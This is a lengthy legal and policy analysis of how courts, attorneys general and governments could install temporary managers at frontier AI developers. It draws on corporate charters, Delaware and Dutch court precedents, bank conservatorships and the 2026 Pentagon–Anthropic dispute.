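A company's charter determines what happens to a founder's votes after death. Under Alphabet's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2022), Page's and Brin's Class B shares become ordinary shares with one vote each. Before that happens, either founder can arrange for the other to cast the dead founder's votes for up to nine months. If both die together, a trustee whom they chose and the board approved can vote their shares for the same period. After that, the heirs' share of the votes would fall from about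 53 per cent to roughly 10 per cent, and other shareholders would control the company.

That trustee would be a useful interim authority, with a known source of power and a fixed end date. The trustee could not run Google DeepMind but could replace the directors of its parent. Alphabet's board should make sure it has already approved someone, because otherwise it may have to choose its own supervisor in the week after both deaths.

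Zuckerberg's voting power would pass to his heirs when he dies. Under Facebook's 2012 charter, Class B shares can pass to an estate, to relatives or to a family trust and keep their ten votes each. Meta tells investors that his shares will go to people or entities he has designated. Those heirs, named in a private document, could elect the whole board.

If the heirs later sold enough shares for Class B to fall below half of the votes, the charter would make the sitting directors harder to replace. They would serve staggered three-year terms, and shareholders could remove them only for cause and could no longer act by written consent. The public investors would then have a majority of the votes, but they would normally need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

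Musk's SpaceX shares can likewise pass to relatives, trusts and some nonprofits without losing their extra votes. Even if his death cancelled the shares tied to Mars and to data centres in space, his heirs would have more than three-quarters of the company's votes, based on the share counts in its listing papers. But SpaceX's charter does not mention executors, whereas Facebook's expressly lets them hold Class B shares. A lawyer for the other shareholders might therefore argue that any shares Musk owned directly would lose their extra votes if they passed to an executor who was not a relative. SpaceX could prevent that dispute by amending the charter while he is alive to vote for the change.

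### If the founder is incapacitated or barred

A founder who falls into a coma still owns their shares. If this happened to Musk at SpaceX, he would also remain chair and chief executive, and the directors could not remove him unless someone could cast his Class B votes. A relative or professional trustee he had already authorised might be able to cast them. Otherwise a court might have to appoint a guardian, and someone could argue that the appointment would convert his shares into ordinary ones under the charter's rules on transfers "by operation of law".

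The board could meanwhile give his duties to Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, and argue that this did not count as removing him. It would need to act quickly because SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic, and confusion over who could sign for SpaceX might affect a second frontier developer.

An Alphabet founder who is incapacitated could lose votes sooner than one who dies, because the nine-month arrangement applies only after a death. If a founder holds Class B shares through a trust for other people and loses exclusive control of how the trust votes, those shares convert automatically. A stroke might therefore change who controls Alphabet before the family announces it. The board should ask both founders now who would vote their shares if they were incapacitated, and have its own lawyers read the trust documents.

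A founder with enough votes can still control a developer after being barred from office. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over posts about taking Tesla private and asked a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any listed company. He settled, giving up Tesla's chair for three years but remaining its chief executive. Even if he were barred, Musk could still elect most of SpaceX's directors, who would appoint his successor, and he could replace them if they chose someone he disliked. A court or agency that wants a founder out of a developer's decisions must also deal with the founder's shares, for example by having a neutral trustee vote them until the bar ends.

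## Courts and attorneys general that can install temporary managers

When directors and owners cannot agree on who runs a company, a judge can decide, and can sometimes appoint an outsider to manage it. In the United States, someone with the right to apply must do so and prove one of a few specific grounds. Stockholders hold most of these rights to apply. Attorneys general have strong powers over charities, but of the developers described so far, only OpenAI is controlled by a charity.

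| Route | Who can apply | What the applicant must show | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on who holds office (Delaware section 225) | A stockholder, a director, or an officer whose post is in dispute | That an appointment, removal or resignation was or was not valid | A decision on who holds the post, a new election, and a freeze on major acts meanwhile |
| Custodian (section 226) | Any stockholder | A failed election, or a divided board that threatens irreparable injury | A tie-breaking vote, management of the company, or its sale |
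| Receiver (section 291) | A creditor or stockholder | Insolvency, and some benefit from having a receiver | Control of the company's assets and affairs |
| Charity enforcement | Mainly an attorney general | A serious breach of duty by directors or trustees | A ban on a transaction, removal, or interim replacements |

### Deciding who holds office

Section 225 lets Delaware's Court of Chancery decide whether a chief executive was validly dismissed. The executive may argue, for example, that the board met without proper notice or that a director who voted for the dismissal no longer had a seat. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the judge can make the company produce relevant records and can order an election if no valid one took place. Both sitting directors and people who claim to be directors can apply, according to *Disputes Over Board Composition or Officer Position*, a guide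 by the law firm Fox Rothschild. Sam Altman could have brought such a case in November 2023, and his lawyers could have cited the apparent conflict between OpenAI's bylaws and its certificate of incorporation.

These cases can reach trial in 90 days or less, as McNally (2017) explains in *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*. OpenAI's crisis was over in five days, so the important order is the status quo order, which a judge can make near the start of a case. The applicant must show a reasonable chance of winning and a threat of irreparable harm, and the judge weighs that harm against the harm the order would do. The order usually leaves the company's current leaders in place. It forbids them to act outside the ordinary course of business without telling the other side, for example by selling major assets or issuing shares.

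Under that standard wording, a frontier developer's managers could go ahead with a disputed release without breaching the order, because releasing models is the company's ordinary business. The applicant should ask the judge for an order that explicitly covers releases, new large training runs, any copying or transfer of model weights, and changes to who controls the servers. The order should also specify who can approve an urgent exception, since a security hole must be fixed without waiting for a hearing.

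Fox Rothschild's guide notes that the judge in a section 225 case will not consider breaches of fiduciary duty or disputes over share ownership unless they determine who holds office. Whether a chief executive misled the board about safety tests would therefore usually be irrelevant. H2O's legal casebook *DGCL Sec. 225* explains that a separate part of the section lets a court remove a director after a felony conviction or a judgment that the director breached a duty to the company. That power is of little use in an emergency because another court must usually have ruled first.

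This route requires the least technical knowledge from a judge, who has to read bylaws and minutes but not safety evaluations. It also makes clear to cloud suppliers and staff whose orders are valid, though it could not have made OpenAI's employees stay.

### A custodian for a deadlocked board

The statute in Justia's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021) lets a court appoint a custodian when an election of directors fails, or when the board is in a harmful deadlock that the stockholders cannot end. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, describes one such deadlock, *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, in which a board of six had split evenly over a business deal, several lawsuits and the future of the chief executive.

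The condition about stockholders would rule out a custodian at most frontier developers. The founder of Meta or SpaceX has enough votes to replace the directors and so can always end a board deadlock, as can the Foundation at OpenAI Group. If Anthropic's board split three to three while a seat that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills was empty, a judge would probably tell the LTBT to fill it.

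A custodian becomes a realistic option only if the holder of the special share also cannot act. The LTBT had four trustees at the time of Anthropic's final prospectus, so they could split two to two over whom to appoint while the company's board was also tied. Any stockholder could then apply for a custodian, including a member of the public with one Class A share. An applicant could also seek a custodian for the OpenAI Foundation. When the corporation is a charity, the applicant must send the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week of filing it, according to FindLaw's *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock*. In a crisis, the applicant should send it on the day of filing.

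The best-known modern custodian ran the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its only directors and joint chief executives. Elting held half the shares, Shawe held 49 per cent, and his mother held the remaining 1 per cent, which he treated as his own. By 2014 the founders were blocking each other's decisions on hiring, acquisitions and pay. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017) records that Shawe also intercepted Elting's mail and read her emails to her lawyers.

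Elting asked for a custodian on 23 May 2014. *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports that the judge refused that December to appoint one before trial, although both the board and the stockholders were deadlocked. In March 2015, after a six-day trial, he appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate lawyer, but only to mediate. Mediation failed, and in August 2015, almost fifteen months after Elting's application, the judge told Pincus to prepare a sale of the company and to serve until the sale as a third director, with a vote on any significant matter that divided the founders.

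The judge had considered making that third vote the whole remedy, but rejected the idea because the founders were young and a court might have had to supervise the company for decades. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale in February 2017, with one justice dissenting over how to read the custodian statute. In May 2018 Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million and took control of the company, even though the court had earlier found that he tried to destroy evidence and lied under oath, and had ordered him to pay about $7.1 million of her legal fees.

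The founders had spent about $27 million on the litigation by July 2016, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global* (2021). TransPerfect (2020) put the cost of the auction at more than $44 million, including over $14 million for Pincus and his law firm, but by then Shawe owned the company and was publicly attacking Pincus and the firm. Between them, Shawe, his mother, the company and one of its employees brought three federal lawsuits against Pincus and a fourth in a Nevada state court. The Court of Chancery discharged Pincus in April 2021, in an *Order of Discharge* that preserved his immunity from suit and his right to have the company pay his legal costs. The dispute over his fees was continuing in August 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *TransPerfect's 'Regurgitated' Skadden Fee Challenge Rejected* (2023).

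The useful part of this precedent for a frontier developer is the third vote. A custodian who votes only on model releases, training runs and the choice of chief executive needs to understand those decisions but doesn't have to manage daily operations such as payroll. The sale is more worrying, because the most likely buyers of a leading developer would be its rivals or the faction with the most money, and there is no particular reason to expect either to be a safer owner.

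### A receiver for an insolvent company

A receiver displaces the board more completely than a tie-breaking custodian does, so the applicant has a harder case to make. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) warns of a "potentially heavy burden" in showing good cause. Even when a company is insolvent, the judge must also see some benefit in appointing a receiver. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* summarises a December 2022 decision in which the Court of Chancery refused to appoint one. Delaware judges have an older power to appoint a receiver for a solvent company in cases of fraud or gross mismanagement, but they very rarely use it.

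A developer could become insolvent if investors stopped funding it while it still owed large sums for computing power. Its cloud supplier, as a creditor, could then ask a court to appoint a receiver. More likely, the company would file for bankruptcy in federal court, and the filing would halt most other proceedings against it. Its managers would normally stay in charge, though the judge could replace them with a trustee for dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement.

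A receiver's job is to protect creditors and stockholders. If the model weights are the most valuable thing the company owns, the receiver has a reason to sell them to whoever pays most. A regulator or attorney general who learns of such a case should ask the judge at the first hearing to forbid any transfer of weights without approval.

### Nexperia: a chief executive suspended in a day

Dutch law allows faster and broader intervention than Delaware law. The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, can act whenever it sees valid reasons to doubt how a company is managed, even if the company is neither deadlocked nor insolvent. In October 2025 it used this power on Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a listed Chinese company. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder.

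Some of Zhang's fellow directors filed the request on Nexperia's behalf on 1 October. *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025) reports that the court granted it within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech, which it had never done before. The judges suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary non-executive director with a decisive vote. They also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. Wingtech still owned the shares but could no longer vote with them. This kind of transfer would stop a controlling founder who has been barred from office from using their shares to keep control of the company.

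The directors had evidence of a specific conflict of interest. Zhang had told Nexperia to order about €200 million of products from a company he controlled, and the court provisionally concluded that Nexperia neither needed nor could use them. He had also dismissed a co-director and several managers shortly before the request. A judge could assess both allegations without expertise in semiconductors. A complaint that a chief executive was underestimating the danger of a new model would be much harder to assess in an afternoon.

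The day before the court acted, the Dutch economics minister had issued an order restricting Nexperia under a 1952 law on the supply of goods. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the court case "completely separate" from that order. The court's summary of a later ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, also denies any link. But according to Hennis, the judges justified acting without a hearing partly by citing the danger that the minister's order and US export restrictions posed to the business. The judges may well have reached their own view of Zhang, but they were responding partly to an emergency that the government had helped create.

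Wingtech appealed on 26 November 2025. According to Just Auto, it argued that decisions taken "in a single day" were flawed, partly because of the state's role. But the court had already held a hearing, and after another it ordered a full investigation on 11 February 2026 and kept the measures in place. The interim managers knew the business. Nexperia had by then made its finance chief, Stefan Tilger, interim chief executive, and the temporary director, Guido Dierick, was a former general counsel of NXP, which Nexperia was once part of.

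The court-appointed officials still lost control of a large part of Nexperia. After the first measures, a rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of the company badly disrupted production. The court's order was not the only cause, because China's government had also blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. In November 2026 the officials said that Wingtech in effect controlled the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

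A Chinese court froze about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $315 million) of Nexperia's assets in August 2026. Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan in the same period of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business or face fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials look for new investors. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. More than thirteen months after the suspension, the case had no end date.

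A US legislator could borrow from the Dutch model by letting a majority of a developer's independent directors ask a court to appoint a temporary director, and by letting the judge transfer a founder's votes to an administrator for a fixed period. The Dutch court also held a proper hearing within days, which is essential when a judge has acted without hearing one side. The order would be weakest abroad. If one faction controls a foreign data centre that holds a copy of the weights, an administrator who holds the founder's votes in Delaware may have no practical way to shut it down.

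### Attorneys general and charities

A charity has no owners who can discipline its directors, so the law gives that job to the state's attorney general. An attorney general can demand records, ask a judge to stop a transaction, and seek the removal of directors or trustees who have seriously breached their duties. The judge appoints any temporary managers. OpenAI's agreements of October 2025 add contractual rights to these powers.

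The strongest precedent for replacing a charity's whole leadership is the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, a trust worth billions of dollars that supports the Kamehameha Schools. Its five trustees each received close to $1 million a year. In August 1997 five prominent local figures published an essay accusing them of mismanagement, and the governor told the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. She asked a court to remove trustees in 1998. The US tax authority then threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left.

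On 7 May 1999 a probate judge temporarily removed four of the estate's five trustees, accepted the resignation of the fifth and gave five interim trustees full control. The interim trustees already knew the estate because the court had earlier appointed them to deal with the tax authority on its behalf. The old trustees were permanently out by the end of the year, and the interim trustees served for about a year and a half before a permanent board took over. The estate kept its tax exemption but had to pay millions of dollars in back taxes.

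This succeeded, although it took 21 months to begin. Conditions were unusually good. The estate mostly owned land and investments, which stay where they are when managers change. Many of the schools' students, parents and teachers had protested against the old trustees and did not want to leave with them. A frontier developer's staff might instead support their removed leaders and follow them to another company.

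Bronster lost her job over the case. In late April 1999, days before the judge acted, Hawaii's state senate refused to confirm her for another term. She was appointed, whereas the attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, but a wealthy organisation with political allies can make it harder for either kind of attorney general to stay in office.

An attorney general can also be too eager to intervene. In July 2002 the Hershey Trust, which held about three-quarters of the votes in the chocolate company for the benefit of a school for poor children, announced that it might sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that year, objected that a sale would hurt the local community. A judge blocked any sale on 4 September, about six weeks after the announcement. The trust's board then voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer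 from Wrigley. Most of the trustees who had favoured a sale left within months, but the court never appointed a temporary manager.

The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale had cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. The children the trust served would probably have been better off with the money. But the town kept its company, which may have mattered more to Fisher because his voters lived in Pennsylvania, although he still lost the election.

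Hershey's structure is the closest match to OpenAI's, because in both a charity controls a company through its votes. The Hershey case suggests that an attorney general could get a sale of OpenAI Group frozen within weeks. It also shows that the interests of the attorney general's voters might decide the matter. An official elected by Californians would have a reason to oppose a safe outcome that required OpenAI to close a large office or merge with a company in another state.

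New York's case against the National Rifle Association shows how a slow case can lose its purpose. The attorney general, Letitia James, had called the gun-rights group a "terrorist organization" while running for office in 2018. In August 2020 she sued to dissolve it over its leaders' spending. A judge threw out that claim in March 2022. In February 2024 a jury found that the longtime chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had misused the group's money, and ordered him to repay about $4.4 million.

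James then asked for an outside monitor over the NRA's finances. In July 2024 the judge, Joel Cohen, barred LaPierre from paid office there for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor, which he thought would be costly and disruptive and might intrude on the group's political speech. LaPierre had resigned six months earlier and the NRA had begun to change its practices, so four years after the suit began, the reason for outside supervision had largely disappeared. A developer that replaced its chief executive during a lawsuit could also argue that it no longer needed supervision, and might add that controlling what its models can write means controlling speech.

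OpenAI, at least, answers to two attorneys general, elected by different voters. If one is close to the company or wants its support in an election, the other can still act. They should agree beforehand who would go to court first, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

Attorneys general have much less power over a developer without a charity. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. A receiver can then wind up the corporation, but that would destroy the company that an interim manager is supposed to preserve. California's unfair competition law is more flexible. It lets the state's attorney general sue any business that breaks the law in the state, and it expressly allows a judge to appoint a receiver to prevent further violations. The attorney general would still need to identify a law that the developer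 had broken.

### Who can sue over a public purpose

Delaware's legislature gave only stockholders with a large enough stake the right to make a public benefit corporation (PBC) follow its stated purpose. Attorneys general and the public have no general right to do so. If everyone affected by an AI model had that right, almost anybody could sue over almost any decision, and few companies would choose to become PBCs. Someone injured by a model can still sue for compensation, but that does not change who runs the company.

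The minimum stake needed to sue differs greatly between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI Group is private, so its stockholders need 2 per cent of the shares between them, which is about $15 billion of stock at the value implied by the Foundation's stake in September 2026. Anthropic is now listed, so investors with $2 million of shares between them can sue. A few employees or a small pension fund could hold that much. They would still have to show that the directors failed the lenient test for balancing profit and purpose.

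Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose although he was neither a shareholder nor a public official. He had helped found the nonprofit and given it tens of millions of dollars, and he argued in federal court that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. A donor usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose, because that is the attorney general's job, so Musk relied on promises he said the founders had made to him personally.

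Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, reverse the restructuring, and award a sum of money. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the sum at $150 billion. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to block OpenAI's plans while the case was pending and offered an early trial instead. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had waited too long to bring it.

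The verdict therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had followed its mission, or whether a court would ever remove a developer's chief executive at a donor's request. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could reach either question. The case produced sworn testimony about the 2023 crisis that no attorney general had made public. But Musk also owned a competing AI company, so a judge asked to put new managers into OpenAI at his request would have had to consider whose interests they would serve. An official or trustee who thinks a donor's complaint has merit should quickly pursue it in their own name.

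### What a temporary manager would face at a developer

Judges tend to appoint people they know and trust, who are mostly lawyers. Pincus had spent his career on corporate transactions, which was the right background for selling a translation company, and he hired an investment bank and a firm of financial consultants to help. A custodian at a frontier developer would also need advisers with similar expertise in AI safety and security from the first day, and those advisers should have no stake in a rival. Few people qualify, and many of them have worked for the company or its competitors. Parties who want a say in the choice should give the judge two or three names with their application.

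The appointee also needs legal protection. Pincus had immunity, and the company had to pay for his defence, but he still faced years of lawsuits. Few AI researchers would accept that risk without similar protection, and the judge should give any technical deputy the same protection.

Keeping these cases secret can be difficult. Court files are normally public, and a filing that describes how to get around a model's safeguards could itself do harm. Delaware lets parties file sensitive material confidentially, with a redacted version for the public. In the Nexperia case, the court ordered everyone to keep silent but lifted the order for all sides after Wingtech announced the outcome on WeChat. A judge should assume that news of an application will leak within a day and have the order protecting the weights ready before it does.

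A sale exposes still more information. One of the final bidders for TransPerfect owned a competitor, and after the auction TransPerfect sued both for more than $300 million, alleging that they had misused confidential information from the sale process. If an AI developer were auctioned, its rivals would have a strong reason to bid just to see its training methods. A custodian could let bidders inspect finances and test results on the company's own machines while withholding the weights and training code.

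The hardest problem is that employees can leave. TransPerfect's chief operating officer blamed a "mass exodus" from its accounting and finance departments on the founders' dispute, and another employee told the court that staff had received "diametrically opposed" orders from the two founders. A custodian can end the contradictory orders, promise that nobody will lose their job for helping either side, and ask the judge to approve retention bonuses. None of this will keep a safety team that believes the wrong side has won. The judge can still forbid departing employees from taking the model weights, and should do so before the first resignations.

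## Government conservatorship and emergency powers

A judge can appoint a temporary manager only after someone applies for one. A government agency can take over a failing bank on its own initiative, often within a weekend. No US, UK or EU law lets an agency take over an AI developer in this way. Governments could use emergency powers to make a developer supply or withdraw a model, and in 2026 the US government used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic.

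### How a government takes over a bank

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and takes charge of banks that fail. The regulator that licensed a bank usually decides when to close it. Regulators must normally put a bank under a receiver or conservator within 90 days if its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Tangible equity is roughly what would be left for the bank's owners after it paid its debts. Regulators can act sooner if the bank cannot pay its depositors, hides its records or operates unsafely.

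Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in two days. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank that morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC immediately acquired all the powers of the bank's directors, officers and shareholders. It removed the senior managers and offered other employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their usual pay.

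On Sunday the government guaranteed every deposit, including those above the normal insurance limit of $250,000. By Monday the FDIC had moved the business into a "bridge bank", a temporary bank under its control, and had hired Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of Fannie Mae, to run it. A bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions, but this one lasted two weeks. On 26 March First Citizens Bank agreed to take over its deposits and buy $72 billion of its loans at a discount of $16.5 billion. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

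### Eighteen years at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, and in 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of them. In July of that year Congress created their regulator, FHFA, and gave it the power to appoint itself their conservator. FHFA did so on 6 September, after both boards consented, and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more, in return for senior shares and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares.

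Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying mortgages throughout their conservatorship. They drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and had paid it roughly $300 billion in dividends by 2019. But the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) was still their conservator in August 2026. The law sets no deadline and lets FHFA decide when to give the companies back. The arrangement has also been profitable for the government. In 2012, FHFA and the Treasury agreed that nearly all the companies' profits would go to the Treasury.

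Shareholders sued over that agreement. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that FHFA had acted within its powers, because the law lets the conservator consider the public's interests as well as the companies'. The court also held that the president can dismiss FHFA's director at will. In March 2025 a new director, Bill Pulte, removed many of the companies' directors and made himself chair of both boards. The conservatorship, which began as a rescue, now let a president's appointee run two of the country's largest financial companies.

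### Resolution plans

The FDIC could act over a weekend because much of the work is done before a bank fails. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks must file resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how they could fail without bringing down the rest of the financial system. A plan identifies the bank's legal entities, its critical operations, and the computer systems and contracts they depend on. The eight largest US banks file every two years.

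The FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, review the plans. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase. If a bank doesn't fix a rejected plan, the two agencies can limit its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. The FDIC also requires plans from some smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022 and failed three months later, which left little time to test the plan.

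AI developers have no equivalent duty. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they govern themselves and how they protect unreleased model weights, but not who would run the company or hold the passwords if their leaders left.

### What existing laws allow

The laws on failing banks do not cover AI developers. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC take over some companies that aren't banks, but only if they earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from finance. A president cannot take over a company unless a statute allows it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back. The following laws come closest to allowing a takeover.

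| Law | What it could let a government do | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Put its own orders first, and perhaps dictate the terms of supply | Seizing the company or choosing its managers |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | Block deals and freeze property that involve foreign interests, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Running an American company |
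| Export controls (US) | Forbid a developer to give foreign nationals access to a model | Replacing managers or taking the weights |
| Military Selective Service Act, section 18 (US) | Take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces | Acting on a safety problem or a leadership dispute |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 (UK) | Block or reverse a purchase of a company or its technology, and appoint someone to supervise the business | Acting when nobody is acquiring anything |
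| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | Requisition property in a grave emergency, under regulations that lapse after 30 days | Acting where ordinary laws would be enough |
| AI Act (EU) | Test a general-purpose model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it | Replacing managers |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under the act, the president can still give government orders priority, make companies accept contracts, and allocate goods and services.

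Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands the government might make under the Act. The first is that a developer supply an existing model without the usual contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, while the developer would argue that it has never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. The second is that the developer retrain the model without its safeguards. This looks more like an order to make a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise, and it might also violate the developer's freedom of speech.

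Neither demand would settle who was in charge of the company. The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement because most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Act by five years. During a lapse, agencies cannot award new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

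Export controls were the fastest of these powers. On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In effect, the government halted a released model for 18 days without a court order or a vote by Anthropic's board.

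Britain's National Security and Investment Act has the most useful wording. It covers purchases of software, algorithms and trade secrets as well as companies, so ministers could probably intervene if a faction tried to sell a model's weights. They could then appoint someone to "conduct or supervise" the activities concerned, which is close to conservatorship. But a dispute among directors would not trigger the Act unless someone also gained control of the company or its assets.

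A legislature can also create new powers quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the UK Parliament took one day to pass a law that let ministers direct steel companies and take control of their assets if the companies disobeyed. The government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner was about to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Ministers could ask for a similar law on AI, but someone could copy the model weights while Parliament debated.

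American AI legislation has mostly concerned information and testing. California and New York both enacted laws in 2025 that require developers to report serious incidents, but neither law lets the state replace a developer's managers. A Senate bill introduced that September by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill would not authorise a takeover, but it would require the department to propose ways to manage superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, including "potential nationalization".

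### Would an AI conservator help?

A conservator could have settled some of the questions that OpenAI's board could not in November 2023. A statute could name one official to speak for the company, and make it an offence for employees or cloud suppliers to withhold passwords or move model weights without that official's consent. The official could keep paying staff and suppliers, so that hospitals and businesses that relied on the company's models would not suddenly lose access to them. Neither investors nor a dismissed chief executive could cancel the appointment by threatening to leave.

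Staff could still leave. A bonus of half their usual pay, like the FDIC's, might not keep people who could earn more at a rival.

Deciding when to appoint a conservator would also be hard. Bank regulators can use a capital ratio, although it did not reveal Silicon Valley Bank's problems in time. No comparable number exists for an AI developer's safety. A narrow trigger, such as insolvency, would miss most dangerous situations, while a broad one, such as "unacceptable risk", would let the government take over almost any developer it disliked.

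The FDIC has closed more than 500 banks since 2008, and it can usually sell a failed bank to a healthy one. A government might need an AI conservator only once in a decade, so the conservator would have no practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, has never run a frontier developer. This inexperience would matter less if the conservator copied FHFA and left most daily work to existing managers. A small team could control releases, large training runs and access to the weights without running the research itself. The conservator would still need money, since a developer in trouble may owe billions of dollars for computing power and has no insurance fund to draw on.

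The more serious objection is that conservatorship would give the government control of the developer's models. A bank's conservator controls loans and deposits, but a frontier developer's conservator could use its models for surveillance or cyberattacks, and could change how they answer millions of people. If a rival developer had captured the government, or the government wanted to punish this developer, conservatorship would remove the last people inside the company who could refuse to cooperate.

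### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives some evidence of how it might use such a power. The Pentagon had used versions of Claude since 2025 under a policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon later demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

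On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Hegseth of trying to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

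Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not cooperate. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power and also work for the military.

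Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

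The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This argument is stronger than the one about disabling installed models, because Anthropic controls how it trains each new version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each version before using it.

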